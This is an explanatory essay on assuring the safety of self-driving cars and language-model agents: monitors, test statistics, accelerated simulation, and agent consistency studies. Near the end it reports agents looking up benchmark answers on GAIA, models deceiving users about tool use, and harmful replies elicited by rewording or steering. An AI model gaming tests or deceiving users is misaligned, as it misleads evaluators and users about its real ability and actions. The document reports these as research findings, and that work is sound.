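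The practical remedy is to give the monitor a simpler source of information than the controller has. A car can avoid an object if it knows how far away the object is, even if it doesn't know what the object is, so the monitor can use laser or radar distances without classifying anything. Auto GCAS uses a map, so it doesn't have to recognise mountains. But simple sensors can fail too. The Air France Airbus lost its stall protection because of ice in a few airspeed probes. Engineers can estimate how often such failures happen only from tests and experience.

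### A monitor that intervenes too often

A monitor has to keep a car safe while letting it do something useful, and assumptions that strengthen the guarantee usually make the car slower.

Suppose the engineers allow for wet roads by having the monitor always assume the car can brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared. Where the car can see only 30 metres ahead, it must then stay below about 11 metres per second, or 40 kilometres an hour, even on a dry day. A 6-kilometre trip at that speed takes nine minutes, compared with six minutes and 40 seconds at 15 metres per second. Passengers might accept that delay, but probably not the delay from a monitor that assumed ice all year round.

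The monitor could estimate the road's grip and relax the limit when the road is dry. This lets the car go faster, but the guarantee then depends on the estimate of grip as well as on the brakes. A sensible compromise is to assume the road is wet unless there is good evidence that it is dry, so that a missing or doubtful reading slows the car rather than making it less safe.

Repeated needless interventions can also tempt an operator to switch the monitor off. A backup that is safe for one vehicle may be unsafe when many use it at once, as in the San Francisco power cut. To rule that out, engineers would need a limit on how many cars could be stopped in the same area, which a monitor inside a single car can't enforce.

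## What testing can and cannot show

A proof that a car always stops in time depends on an assumption about its brakes, and engineers check such assumptions by testing. They can also test behavior that nobody knows how to prove correct. For example, they can test a car around pedestrians on a real street even if nobody can define a pedestrian mathematically. But each test covers a single occasion, so to predict the next million trips, engineers have to generalize from the cases they have tried to the ones they haven't.

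### The rule of three

A delivery robot that crosses 1,000 roads without an accident may be very safe, or it may have been lucky. If each crossing independently has a probability *p* of ending in an accident, the chance of *n* safe crossings in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 1,000 crossings, this is about 37% if *p* is 1 in 1,000, but about 0.004% if *p* is 1 in 100.

By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would give the clean record less than a 5% chance. The largest value that survives satisfies:

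(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 safe crossings, the 95% upper bound on the robot's accident rate is about 3 in 1,000.

The 95% confidence level means that if the robot's true failure rate were above 3 in 1,000, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is lower, because that probability also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test.

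### Miles without a death

The best-known use of this calculation is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND. In 2013, American road traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a company would need to drive them about 275 million miles without a death (3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸)). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

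More common events need far fewer miles, but showing that a car is somewhat better than human drivers takes far more. In the lower row of this table, the cars really are 20% better, and the test has an 80% chance of showing that they are better at all:

| Miles needed, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show a rate no worse than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
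| To show a rate below the human one, if it is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Those hundred cars would take about 500 years to drive the 11 billion miles. If their death rate were 80% below that of human drivers, roughly 580 million miles would be enough.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies can't establish safety by test-driving their cars before release. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are almost exactly the distance they calculated would be needed to assess the risk of deaths, and at its spring 2026 pace the company would cover that distance again in about 16 months. Their assumption of a hundred-car fleet is therefore out of date, but their conclusion holds up well. Waymo accumulated most of those miles by running a taxi service, so the public was already using the cars before the company had the evidence.

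### Software that must almost never fail

Designers of flight-control software aim for much lower failure rates. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Testing one computer until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 in parallel would take 114 years to produce a single failure. Showing that the system meets the target through testing without any failures would take three times as long.

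At 25 miles an hour, the death rate for human drivers in Kalra and Paddock's report is one death in about 3.7 million hours. The target for flight-control software is about 2,700 times stricter, so a large taxi fleet may eventually be able to measure its death rate, but no feasible amount of testing could show that flight software meets its target.

To save time, developers might fix each bug that testing reveals, plot how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a program whose failure probability per input had fallen to about 0.0008 after its developers removed six bugs. On that trend, reaching the flight-control target would require removing 23 bugs, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing.

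They allow one exception, for software that has to respond only once a month. If testers can run each case in a tenth of a second, reaching the same target takes 16 days. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. A self-driving car makes decisions many times a second, so it is much closer to the flight-control system.

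### Adding other evidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, combine that knowledge with test results using conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only the beliefs she can defend, and the method uses the least favourable probability distribution that fits them.

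Suppose design checks make her 80% confident that the delivery robot's accident rate is at most 1 in 10,000. She wants to be 95% confident that it is at most 1 in 1,000. In the worst case, the other 20% of her belief sits just above 1 in 1,000. After *n* safe crossings, the odds in favour of the lower rate are:

(0.8 × 0.9999^*n*)/(0.2 × 0.999^*n*)

The odds reach 19 to 1, or 95%, after about 1,730 crossings, compared with the 3,000 that the rule of three requires. If she had started at 50% instead of 80%, she would have needed about 3,270, so weak prior evidence would not have reduced the testing she needed. Justifying the 80% is the hard part. One basis for it is the history of similar systems that passed similar checks, if enough of them exist.

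### When the software changes

These calculations assume that the system stays the same during and after the test, but companies often update their cars' software. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), testing supports a reliability claim only for the version of the software that was tested, and each version needs some road testing of its own.

Counting only the miles driven on the current software version is a severe requirement. Waymo's fleet drove about 17 million miles a month from April to June 2026. If a fleet of that size received new software every month, a month without a death would give an upper bound on that version's death rate of about 18 per 100 million miles, which is 16 times the human rate.

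A developer who wants to count test miles driven before a software update needs to argue that they are still evidence about the new version. Counting them all would be reckless, because an update can introduce new faults. Waymo's August 2025 release caused cars to pass stopped school buses, and no amount of driving on the previous version could have revealed that. But if an update changes only how the car parks, discarding all the earlier miles seems wasteful.

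When developers update a self-driving car's software, they can replay recorded drives through the old and new versions to help judge whether the old version's driving record still applies. If both versions give the same commands on 99% of the recorded miles, the old record is still relevant to driving of that kind, and testers can concentrate on the other 1%. However, a replay doesn't show how other drivers would have reacted where the new version acts differently, and it covers only situations in the recordings.

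Another approach is to judge how likely it is that the change has made things no worse. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which a car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, with its software unchanged. The assessor is 80% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, she can be 84.4% confident that the summer rate is at most 1 in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%, about the same effect as adding 120 failure-free summer scenarios.

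An exchange rate of roughly eight to one is steep, considering that summer driving is probably easier. Further winter evidence adds less and less because it can't remove her 10% doubt that the seasons compare as she thinks. The "no worse" judgement is harder to make for software updates, which the paper leaves to future work. Weather records can show that summer has less rain, but no equivalent record exists for a retrained neural network.

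The old data also have to distinguish between types of error. A safety monitor may brake needlessly or fail to brake for a hazard, and some logs record both only as errors. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

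### Making rare events common

Simulators can run many miles quickly without harming anyone, but most simulated miles are as uneventful as real ones. Importance sampling speeds up testing by making dangerous events more common in the simulation, then correcting the results for their increased frequency.

Let *f*(*x*) be the probability of a situation *x* in real driving and *g*(*x*) its probability in the test. *I*(*x*) is 1 if the car crashes in that situation and 0 if it doesn't. After *N* simulated runs, the estimated crash probability is:

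(1/*N*) × the sum over all runs of *I*(*x*)·*f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*)

Each crash is weighted by *f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*), where *f*(*x*) is the probability of situation *x* in reality and *g*(*x*) is its probability in the test. On average this gives the true crash probability, because *g*(*x*) cancels and leaves the sum of *I*(*x*)·*f*(*x*), where *I*(*x*) is 1 if the situation leads to a crash and 0 otherwise.

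For example, suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the car on 1 trip in 10,000, and the car hits 1 in 50 of them. The true probability of a collision is then 2 in a million trips. An ordinary simulation of 10,000 trips would most likely contain no collisions. If the testers make a pedestrian step out in half the runs, they can expect 5,000 such runs and 100 collisions. Each collision has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/10,000, or 2 in a million, with a typical error of about 10%. Ordinary simulation would need 50 million trips to be as accurate.

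The method relies on the testers knowing what is dangerous. Suppose a deer also runs out on 1 trip in a million and the car always hits it, so the true probability of a collision is 3 in a million. If the testers haven't thought of making deer more common, there is a 99% chance that none appears in 10,000 runs. The estimate will then be about 2 in a million, a third too low, but the calculated error will still be about 10%. The weights must also be right. If pedestrians step out five times as often as the testers assumed, the estimate for pedestrian collisions will be a fifth of the true value.

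### Searching for the likeliest failure

Developers can find and fix faults without knowing the crash rate. In adaptive stress testing, a search program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's movements, and looks for the most probable sequence that makes the system fail. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 for aircraft collision avoidance.

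If the disturbances at successive moments have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the search tries to maximise log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … among sequences that end in a failure. Suppose a car crashes if three things go wrong in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 10, and also if a single sensor error occurs with a probability of 1 in 10,000. In base-10 logarithms, the three mishaps score −3 and the sensor error scores −4, so the search ranks the three mishaps higher. The program learns from each run which disturbances bring the car closer to a crash, so it doesn't have to try sequences blindly.

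Knowing the most likely failure doesn't give the overall failure rate. The most likely failure sequence might have a probability of one in a million, while 10,000 other sequences each have a probability of one in 10 million. Together, those would cause a failure in about one run in 1,000.

### TeraSim

In a 2023 *Nature* study, Shuo Feng and colleagues combined a learned search with importance sampling. They trained a neural network, using only the moments when a crash was a real possibility, to decide when the surrounding traffic should do something dangerous. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open-source simulator built on this work, puts the speed-up in testing at between 1,000 and 100,000 times.

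TeraSim starts with a model of ordinary traffic that its developers calibrated with recordings of real driving. They add "adversities", each with a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. For instance, a driver who comes within 20 metres of a car travelling at least 5 metres per second slower may fail to brake. The simulator makes adversities more frequent where they are likely to matter, then corrects the crash rate to account for the increase.

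Researchers tested the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 episodes over 936 hours of computing. They estimated that it crashed once every 240 miles, compared with once every 540,000 miles for an average human driver, which makes its estimated crash rate about 2,000 times as high.

The planner received perfect information about traffic lights and nearby objects, so the rate doesn't include crashes that start with a camera missing something. The paper gives no margin of error and doesn't compare the rate with Autoware's record on real roads. The test is also a poor demonstration of the acceleration, because at one crash every 240 miles, an ordinary simulation could easily cover the 24,000 miles needed to produce about 100 crashes. Acceleration becomes valuable for cars that hardly ever crash, but its results are much harder to check for those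 cars.

TeraSim also found a crash that the team presents as an unknown unsafe event. A car cut in front of the Autoware vehicle, which braked to a stop and then pulled away so slowly that the car behind ran into it. Nobody had scripted this sequence. The simulator produced it by combining two behaviors the developers had supplied, an aggressive cut-in and a driver's failure to brake.

### What a simulator leaves out

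A simulator contains only what its makers built into it or drew from their data. If nobody has modelled wet leaves, the simulated wheels won't slip on them, however many miles the car drives. A simulator with a single driverless car can't reproduce the queue for remote help during the San Francisco power cut. Generative models can produce scenes that nobody wrote, but someone then has to decide whether each is possible and how often it would happen. Sun and colleagues warn that the road users in such scenes behave less and less realistically as a simulation goes on.

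*Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) reviews 110 studies on finding or creating rare, difficult situations for self-driving cars. The limitations discussed in these studies include unrealistic scenarios and the gap between simulated and real driving.

Running more simulations doesn't close the gap between simulated and real results. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) attribute the difference between a simulated and a real estimate to chance in the simulated sample, chance in the real sample, and the simulator's bias. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios, or 3.4%. After some improvements, the simulator gives 58 near misses in 2,000 runs, or 2.9%, which passes their test of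 agreement. The testers then run 50,000 simulated scenarios and get 2.83%, plus or minus 0.15 percentage points.

That narrow margin applies to the near-miss rate in simulation. The real rate is still uncertain by about 1.6 percentage points either way, because only 500 of the scenarios were real. If the test counted deaths instead of near misses, 500 real scenarios would almost certainly contain none, so they could hardly be used to check the simulator.

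### Scenario tests or more miles

Developers also test cars in a simulator or on a closed track, using lists of scenarios such as a child running out from behind a parked van. Zhao and colleagues show that using such lists isn't always a better way to find faults than driving at random.

Suppose a company can run 1,000 tests on a self-driving car. It lists 100 types of scenario and tests each type ten times. The car has one fault, which appears in 10% of the scenarios of a single type. Ten tests of that type have a 65% chance of revealing it. If the type makes up only 0.1% of real driving, 1,000 scenarios chosen at random from real driving have about a 10% chance of revealing the fault, so testing from the list is much better. But if the type makes up 20% of real driving, random testing is almost certain to reveal the fault, while testing from the list still has a 65% chance.

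Finding more faults in a self-driving car's software doesn't necessarily make the car much safer. Research at IBM found that over 60% of the faults in some of its large systems each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation on average. Fixing one such fault barely improves the reliability of a single machine. But in a fleet of 4,500 robotaxis running the same software, a fault like that would cause a failure nearly once a year.

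Testers estimate an overall failure rate by weighting the failure rate for each type of scenario by that type's share of real driving, so the estimate leaves out failures in any type they didn't list.

### A guarantee about the average

Conformal prediction uses past errors to put a margin around each new prediction. A self-driving car might predict where a pedestrian will be in one second. Engineers take 999 past predictions that they didn't use for training, measure how far off each was, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. If the 950th error is 0.8 metres, the car allows for the pedestrian being anywhere within 0.8 metres of the predicted spot.

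The guarantee holds if the 1,000 cases, old and new, could equally well have come in any order. The new case's error is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 950 smallest. This works for any prediction method, although an inaccurate one gives a wide margin.

But the 95% is an average over all conditions. If the margin covers the pedestrian's true position 97% of the time in dry weather and 77% in rain, and 90% of cases are dry, the overall coverage is 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 77% = 95%. The guarantee holds, but the margin fails nearly one time in four in the rain. If the car moves to a city where 40% of cases are wet, overall coverage falls to 89%, and the guarantee no longer applies because the new cases don't resemble the old ones.

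Engineers can fix the problem for rain by calculating a separate margin from rainy cases. They can do the same for any group they can name and have enough data on, but they can't give every individual case its own guarantee. Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved in 2014 that, when conditions vary continuously, a method that guaranteed 95% coverage in each exact set of conditions, with no assumptions about the data, would have to give ranges of infinite average width. This is because no exact set of conditions ever repeats, so past errors are informative only if similar conditions produce similar errors. That assumption may be wrong for a condition nobody has encountered before.

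### Testing for a condition nobody listed

Mileage, simulation and scenario tests differ most in what they can show about a condition that nobody thought of:

| Method | Can the condition appear in the test? | What a test without failures supports |
|---|---|---|
| Driving on public roads | Yes, as often as it occurs there | A limit on failures from all causes together, if future driving is similar |
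| Simulation | Only if it combines things already in the simulator | A limit on failures in the simulated world |
| Listed scenarios | Only by accident | Safe behaviour in those scenarios |

Road mileage has the advantage of covering conditions nobody listed in advance. If a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, the upper bound on its death rate covers deaths involving weather balloons and fallen boats as well as red lights. But the bound reflects each condition only as often as it occurs. A condition that arises once in a billion miles will probably never appear in 275 million, and the record then contains no evidence about how the car would respond to it. A company's log can support a Good–Turing estimate of how often new kinds of events will occur, but that estimate doesn't show how the car would respond to them.

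A rate per mile is still a reasonable guide if rare conditions affect one car at a time. A condition that occurred once in a billion miles and always killed someone would add only 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles, less than a tenth of the human rate. The rate is not a reliable guide for conditions that affect a whole fleet at once, such as a blackout, because the cars' miles are then not independent trials. A fleet that has driven 100 million miles and been through two blackouts without trouble has had only two trials of a blackout. With *n* = 2, the formula behind the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 78% on the chance of trouble in the next blackout.

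## How consistently language-model agents repeat a result

Consistency is much easier to measure in software agents than in vehicles. A developer can give an agent the same task a hundred times and count the successes, but a taxi company can't repeatedly stage the same blackout to test its cars.

A language-model agent is a language model that an ordinary program, called a scaffold, connects to tools such as a web browser or a customer database. The scaffold gives the model a task and a list of tools. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the model writes a final answer. Each step depends on the earlier ones, so two runs that differ by a word near the start can go on to take quite different steps.

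### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two agents each solve 80% of a large set of tasks. The first solves the same 80% on every run, while the second has a 0.8 chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both get about the same score on a single run. Over eight runs, the share of tasks solved in all eight is 80% for the first agent but only 0.8^8, or about 17%, for the second.

Researchers use two measures to separate such agents. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* succeed, both averaged over the tasks. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then for that task:

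pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^*k* = *p*^*k*

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Pass@8 | 80% | over 99.99% |
| Pass^8 | 80% | 17% |

Pass@8 is the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds. It is useful to a programmer who can run an agent eight times and keep any version that passes a good set of automatic tests. An airline whose agent issues refunds can't pick the best of eight attempts, because the first one issues the refund. Pass^8 is more relevant to the airline, because it is the chance that eight customers who make the same request all get the right answer.

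Consistency doesn't necessarily make the total score easier to forecast. On the same 100 tasks, the steady agent scores exactly 80 every time and the erratic agent scores 80, give or take 4. But on 100 new tasks drawn at random from the same large pool, both score 80, give or take 4, because the number of tasks the steady agent can't do varies from draw to draw. If customers start sending mostly requests the steady agent can't handle, its success rate falls sharply, while the erratic agent's stays at 80%. But the steady agent's owner can learn which requests it fails and send those to a person.

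### Five runs of every task

The most detailed measurements come from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a paper by a Princeton University team (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) at the machine-learning conference ICML. The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. The first set was 165 questions from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants in which an agent has to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. The second was 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. The team excluded τ-bench's other 24 airline tasks because other researchers had found mistakes in them.

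Every agent attempted every task five times. The team set the temperature to zero where it could, which left rounding and server load as the main sources of variation within the model. Reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, so they ran on default settings.

The team then changed the conditions. It had another model, GPT-4o, write five paraphrases of each task, made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%, and altered the format of dates, field names and other data. After each task, it asked the agent to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100.

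To measure outcome consistency, the team took the share of successful runs for each task, *p̂*, and averaged this quantity over all tasks:

(2*p̂* − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds five times or fails five times, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. An agent that always fails therefore scores 1. Using five runs also inflates the score of an inconsistent agent. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but it would score about 0.2 on average, because five runs can't split evenly and sometimes all have the same result.

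The first version of the paper had a mistake in this formula, which four readers pointed out. The original formula gave a score of zero to every task on which the runs disagreed at all, so one failure in five runs counted the same as two. The published paper uses the corrected formula.

### What the scores show

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, gives current values for all 15 agents. Its leaderboard appears to combine the two sets of tasks:

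| Measure | Lowest agent | Highest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Same types of action across runs | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Same order of actions across runs | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Telling successes from failures | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Success on paraphrased tasks, relative to the originals | 0.76 | 0.96 |

The agent with the highest success rate, 80%, has an outcome consistency of 0.85. That score implies that between about 16% and 23% of its tasks had mixed results over the five runs, and that it solved between about 61% and 75% of tasks every time. The steady agent would have solved 80% every time and the erratic agent 33%, so this agent is closer to the steady one. It is still far from consistent enough for an airline to let it handle refunds unsupervised.

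Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. Their overall reliability score combines consistency, robustness and the quality of the agents' confidence ratings. It rose moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

That comparison depends somewhat on the scales. The overall reliability score ranges from 0.69 to 0.87 across agents, so even the lowest-scoring agent is fairly close to a perfect score. Between the lowest and highest values on the dashboard, the shortfall from a perfect score shrinks by 76% for success and 58% for reliability. Reliability does lag, but by less than it might appear from two lines on a chart.

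Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. The team suggests that a larger model has more ways to solve a problem and so varies more between runs. Weak models probably also score higher on consistency because they fail consistently. The agent that solves 16.7% of tasks has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while one that solves 50.3% has the lowest consistency of all.

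The agents tended to choose similar types of action on each run but in a different order. Suppose an agent looks up the customer, then the flight, then issues a refund, and on the next run looks up the flight first. The agent scores 1 for the types of action and 0.33 for their order. By definition, the score for order can never exceed the score for types, so only the size of the gap is informative. Whether the order matters depends on the task. An agent can safely look up the flight before the customer, but it should check the customer's identity before paying a refund.

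Agents had more trouble with reworded tasks than with failed tool calls. A paraphrase score of 0.84 means that an agent that solves 75% of tasks as originally worded solves 63% when they are reworded. Most agents coped well with failed tool calls, but the test program retried many of those calls itself, which made the test easier because some faults never reached the agents.

### Knowing the rate but not the failures

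Calibration is the match between an agent's stated confidence and its success rate. A score of 0.93 means that the two differ by 7 percentage points on average. Recent models are much better calibrated than older ones, but they have improved less at telling their successes from their failures. The measure of this ability is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5, and the agents score between 0.54 and 0.75. On the GAIA benchmark, some of the newest models do worse than older ones.

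An agent that reports 70% confidence after every task and solves 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone decide which answers to check. British doctrine made a similar claim about aircraft, that their results are predictable in total but not individually. The agent's rating is also weak as a forecast, because the agent gives it after finishing the task, when it has already seen any error messages.

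Rabanser and colleagues tested one scaffold per set of tasks and acknowledge that other scaffolds could give quite different results. They also point out that a temperature of zero may overstate consistency, since developers often use a higher one to get better answers. On GAIA, some agents could open a file containing the answers, and others went to websites that host copies of them. Looking up the answers would make an agent appear both capable and consistent. The team closed these routes before publishing the final results.

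### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

One objection to this line of research is that a sufficiently capable agent will be reliable anyway. An agent that solves every task is perfectly consistent, so developers might as well concentrate on getting agents to solve more tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only at the limit, and that current agents are far from it. But the objection is stronger than this reply suggests, because capability limits inconsistency well before it reaches perfection. If attempts are independent, an agent's pass^8 can't be lower than its average success rate raised to the eighth power, or higher than the average itself. That range is 17% to 80% when the average is 80%, but only 92% to 99% when the average is 99%.

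But the best agent on the dashboard solves 80% of its tasks, and at that rate the range is close to its widest. Developers also tend to give better agents harder tasks, which lowers their success rates again. For now, two agents with the same average can behave very differently, and only repeated runs will show the difference.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, produced the best-known estimates and revised them in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). According to a blog review, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR pays people to do software tasks, averages the times of those who succeed, and gives the same tasks to the models with no time limit.

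GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. *tdko's Shortform*, on LessWrong, relays these figures, which come from the earlier set of tasks. A user who needs GPT-5 to succeed four times in five, instead of one in two, therefore has to give it tasks less than a fifth as long. For o3, an older OpenAI model, the horizons were 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes. From o3 to GPT-5, the 50% horizon grew by about half and the 80% horizon by only a quarter.

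Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon further. If the odds of success fall smoothly with the logarithm of task length, GPT-5's two figures imply a horizon of about 4 minutes at 95% success and about 30 seconds at 99%. These are extrapolations and the exact values are unreliable, but they show that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to which tasks a model can complete with near certainty.

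The gap between GPT-5's 50% and 80% time horizons does not measure its consistency. On tasks that take people 25 minutes, GPT-5 might solve the same 80% every time, or it might solve each one on 80% of attempts. If it had the same chance of failing in every minute's worth of work, a 50% horizon of 137 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. The actual 80% horizon is 25 minutes, which hints that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and that GPT-5 fails some short tasks and solves some long ones, as a fairly consistent agent would.

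The time horizon also doesn't show how long an agent can work unsupervised, because it measures how long the tasks take people. It depends on which tasks are included, too. GPT-5's estimated 50% horizon rose by 55% when METR changed its task set.

### Systematic and random errors

An agent that repeats the same mistake needs a different remedy from one that makes a new mistake each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two by splitting a model's error into a systematic part, the bias, and a random part, the variance:

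error = bias² + variance

For the steady and erratic agents, a success counts as 1, a failure counts as 0, and the error is the squared distance from 1. The erratic agent averages 0.8 on each task, so its bias² is 0.2² = 0.04, its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and its average error is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2. Random variation therefore accounts for 80% of its error. The steady agent has the same average error, but all of it comes from bias.

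Hägele and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models at least 30 times on each question. The tasks included multiple-choice science questions and repairs to real software, with the repairs scored by the tests they passed. The random share of the models' error grew as they reasoned longer or took more actions. This is partly because harder questions take longer, but even on the same question, long attempts were more random than short ones, though about as accurate. As the Qwen3 models got larger, the random share of their error fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones.

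Averaging several answers reduces only the random part of the error. With *E* answers, the error becomes bias² + variance/*E*, and the team confirmed this pattern with o4-mini by averaging up to 32 answers. Averaging eight would cut the erratic agent's error from 0.2 to 0.06 and leave the steady agent's at 0.2. Averaging across different models helps less when they make the same mistakes. An agent also can't average over repeated attempts at an action it can't undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

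The Princeton scores can be analyzed in the same way, because outcome consistency equals 1 minus four times the variance. After a correction for the small number of runs, random variation accounts for roughly 19% to 28% of the error of the four most successful agents on the dashboard, so most of their failures are on tasks they usually fail.

This is compatible with the picture of models failing at random, because the two studies count different things. If an agent gives five different wrong answers to a question, it scores as consistent on the Princeton measure because it failed all five times. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues count switching between wrong answers as random error. It can therefore be quite predictable whether an agent will fail, even if the way it fails varies unpredictably.

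They infer that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, their tasks all had clear right answers, and they concede that systematic error could dominate if developers train a model towards the wrong objective.

Totals are easier to forecast when errors are independent and random than when they are systematic. Independent random errors tend to cancel, while the rate of systematic errors changes with the mix of tasks.

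### Behaviour too rare to appear in a test

A developer may test a model on a thousand requests and then release it to users who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast the rare bad responses that such a small test would miss. They estimate the probability that each test request produces a given bad response, even if that probability is tiny. Then they look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of requests.

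One form of extreme value theory suggests that each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the logarithm of the highest failure probability by the same fraction. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the worst of 10,000 should have a probability of about 10^−2.7, or 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. Testers can therefore use 1,000 requests that all received harmless responses to predict that a larger set will include one that fails fairly often.

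The team fitted this line to the ten highest probabilities in each test. When it used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of its forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is a wide margin, but fitting a bell curve to all the scores did worse and usually underestimated the risk.

A rare failure also becomes likely over enough requests. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a bad response, the chance of at least one bad response is 63%.

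Measuring such small probabilities directly takes many responses. If a model fails on a request once in 10,000 times, a sample of 500 responses has a 95% chance of containing no failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling, the technique that makes crashes more common in simulators. They alter a model's internal signals so that it gives harmful responses more often, then correct the estimate for the change. With this method, they could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses.

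They also showed that a single response can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most probable token. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Ordinary rewording could matter even more. For one request, the worst of 25 paraphrases raised another model's probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

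A forecast for one request is therefore a poor guide to the next, but forecasting across a whole population of requests can still work. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their paraphrased requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. Their method needs access to the model's internals, and they tested it only on single replies from models that don't reason at length, not on agents.

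Both forecasts assume that future requests come from the same population as the test requests. Jones and colleagues point out that people who want to misuse a model may adapt to it, which would break that assumption.

### Forecasts made before a release

OpenAI has tested whether it can predict how often a new model will misbehave with real users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) removed the last reply from users' conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write a replacement. An automatic grader then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, the team repeated the count in real conversations with the new model.

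This gave 60 forecasts over three releases, most of them within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That figure overstates how accurate the forecasts were, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, and any method that gets their rough order right will correlate well.

A harder test is to compare the forecasts with the assumption that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate was in 11 of 20 categories, but it was no better on average. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, the simulation was closer in 8. Across the releases, it predicted the direction of changes that large 84% of the time.

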